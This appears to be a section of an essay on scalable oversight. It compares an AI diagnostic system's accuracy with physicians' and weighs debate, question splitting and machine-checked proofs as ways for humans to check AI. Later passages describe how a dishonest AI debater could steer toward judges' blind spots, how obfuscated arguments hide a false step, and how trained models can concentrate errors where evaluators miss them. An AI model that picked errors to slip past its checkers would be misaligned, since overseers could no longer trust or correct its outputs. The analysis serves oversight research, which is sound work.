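In October 2026, Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO, an AI system for diagnosis. The system simulates a panel of clinical experts, selects questions and tests, and updates its possible diagnoses as results arrive (Reuters, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, 2026). It correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (EconoTimes, *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, 2026). Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and physicians 47%.

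If a physician replaced the AI's diagnosis with their own at every disagreement, accuracy on the hard cases would fall from 83% to 36%. The physician can improve on the AI's diagnosis only when they are right and the AI is wrong. If the physician's mistakes are independent of the AI's, this happens in 0.17 × 0.36, or about 6%, of cases, while the AI is right and the physician wrong in 0.83 × 0.64, or about 53%. The table shows the results for both sets of cases.

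| Cases | AI alone | Physician alone | Physician is right when only one of them is | Best possible joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 83% | 36% | 10% | 89% |
| Emergency | 80% | 47% | 18% | 89% |

To reach 89%, a physician would have to overrule the AI in every case where only the physician was right and in none where only the AI was. A realistic physician might object in 60% of the hard cases where only they are right. They would then improve on the AI only if they objected in fewer than about 7% of the cases where only the AI is right. The potential gain is even smaller if the two tend to fail on the same cases, as people and AI did in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

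Despite this arithmetic, physicians may be useful as checkers. The study compared the AI with individual physicians rather than teams of specialists, and did not ask the physicians to check its diagnoses. A physician who would never have thought of a rare disease may still notice that it doesn't fit a patient's blood test. Scalable oversight relies on this difference between finding an answer and checking one. Even objections that are usually wrong may be worthwhile if they lead to another test instead of a new diagnosis.

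A physician's general competence is no longer enough reason to let them overrule the AI. They need a specific reason to think a particular diagnosis is wrong, such as a fact about the patient that the AI did not have. A course that only made physicians more willing to object would probably lower accuracy.

### Giving the judge less to do

Supporters of scalable oversight can reply that the judge never has to match the AI's overall ability. In the dispute over invoices, someone who could not add up 1,024 numbers can still read one of them. The judge in a strict debate also gives only one verdict, whereas someone who checks every step and is right on 95% of them will get 20 in a row right only 36% of the time.

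The reply is convincing where a dispute comes down to something the judge can check, such as a quotation, a calculation or a program's output. The judge must also be reliable on the particular point the debate reaches. A dishonest debater could steer towards points that judges usually get wrong, so judges' average accuracy may be misleading. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and that a varied jury may reduce the risk. In their own experiment, human judges did best, at 65%, when their votes were weighted by confidence.

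Splitting a question into narrower parts can also leave out the issue people need to judge. When Xu and colleagues split questions this way, people's accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on fact-finding, but it did not improve on deception and fell by 42 points on a set of graduate-level science questions. These figures come from only 122 questions across all the sources. Splitting failed on deception because the model, given a conversation in which an AI might have been acting suspiciously, created subtasks about the conversation's topic, such as gardening advice, and none about whether the AI was being deceptive. The people who answered the subtasks therefore could not tell whether it was.

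Another reply is that debate makes hidden errors easy to see. If an assistant fails to mark a cancer, a radiologist has to search the whole scan to find it. In a debate, a second AI would have an incentive to point it out, and the judge would only have to look at that spot. Debate would turn omission errors, which explaining automation bias to people did not reduce, into claims that someone can check.

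Debate works if the opposing AI can find the error and show the judge convincing evidence of it. When judges in Khan and colleagues' debates were wrong, the most common reason was that the debater with the right answer had argued badly, usually by choosing poor quotations. Better debaters may therefore solve part of the problem, but two copies of the same model may both overlook an error. Jain and colleagues also tried a one-turn debate in which raters saw one argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. This neither helped nor harmed the raters, perhaps because they ignored it.

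Debate can also fail when both sides know that an argument is wrong but neither can say where. A dishonest debater might build a long argument from hundreds of plausible steps, one of which is false. If the honest debater cannot find that step, the judge sees no specific fault and may accept the conclusion. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Theorists have proposed debate rules to deal with such arguments, but the experiments with human judges described here used short exchanges and did not test those rules.

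A machine-checked proof removes the human reader from most of the checking. The author writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program verifies that every step follows from the previous ones. The program's accuracy doesn't fall when errors are rare or a false argument is elegant, as a human reader's can. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, more than any team of human referees could have read closely in a short time. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% came with code for a computer to check.

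People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means. A program can verify a proof of the wrong theorem, for example one whose definitions accidentally exclude the difficult cases. But a theorem's statement and definitions are usually much shorter than its proof, and they do not get longer when the AI finds a cleverer argument. This reply therefore largely succeeds for mathematics. It also works for software if someone can state precisely what a program must do, which is often the hard part. No formal language can settle whether a patient has pneumonia or whether a job applicant deserves an interview, because the answer depends on facts about the world or on people's values.

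### Errors chosen to escape notice

The studies of pilots, doctors and programmers cover accidental errors and errors that researchers planted. Some of the planted errors were subtle, but no AI chose them based on what the checkers tended to miss. An AI with the goal of getting a wrong answer accepted would have a reason to choose errors that way.

An average catch rate for accidental errors can be a poor guide to the catch rate for deliberate ones. Suppose a checker catches 90% of errors of each of nine kinds and none of a tenth kind. The checker catches 81% of accidental errors if they are spread equally across all ten kinds, but catches none if an AI knowingly makes only the tenth kind. Training the checker on the other nine kinds would raise the average without fixing this weakness.

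Wen and colleagues' models fall somewhere in between. Their training had no stated aim of deceiving anyone, but it favoured whatever evaluators approved, including errors the evaluators couldn't see. Errors can therefore concentrate in a judge's blind spots even if the AI doesn't intend it. Ordinary accuracy tests may not reveal this, because the share of correct outputs can stay the same.

The debate experiments only partly cover deliberate deception. One side always argues for a wrong answer, but the researchers assigned it that answer, and the judge knows one side is wrong. Khan and colleagues caution that their models had been trained in ways that encourage honesty, and that debate may not work with deceptive models. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people had a single AI adviser and no opponent to expose it, and the AI had little advantage when arguing for the truth over arguing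 for a falsehood.

Xu and colleagues' questions on deception offer a little direct evidence about human judges. On one set, people were right 83% of the time and the AI 82%. On another, which tested whether they could recognise sabotage by an AI agent, people were right 42% of the time and the AI 58%. People were better at noticing social manipulation and familiar signs of fraud, while the AI was better at finding technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine operations. The human judges were members of the public with no relevant training. To find out whether training helps, researchers could pay one team to slip errors past both trained and untrained professionals, let it adapt after each round, and compare the two groups' results.
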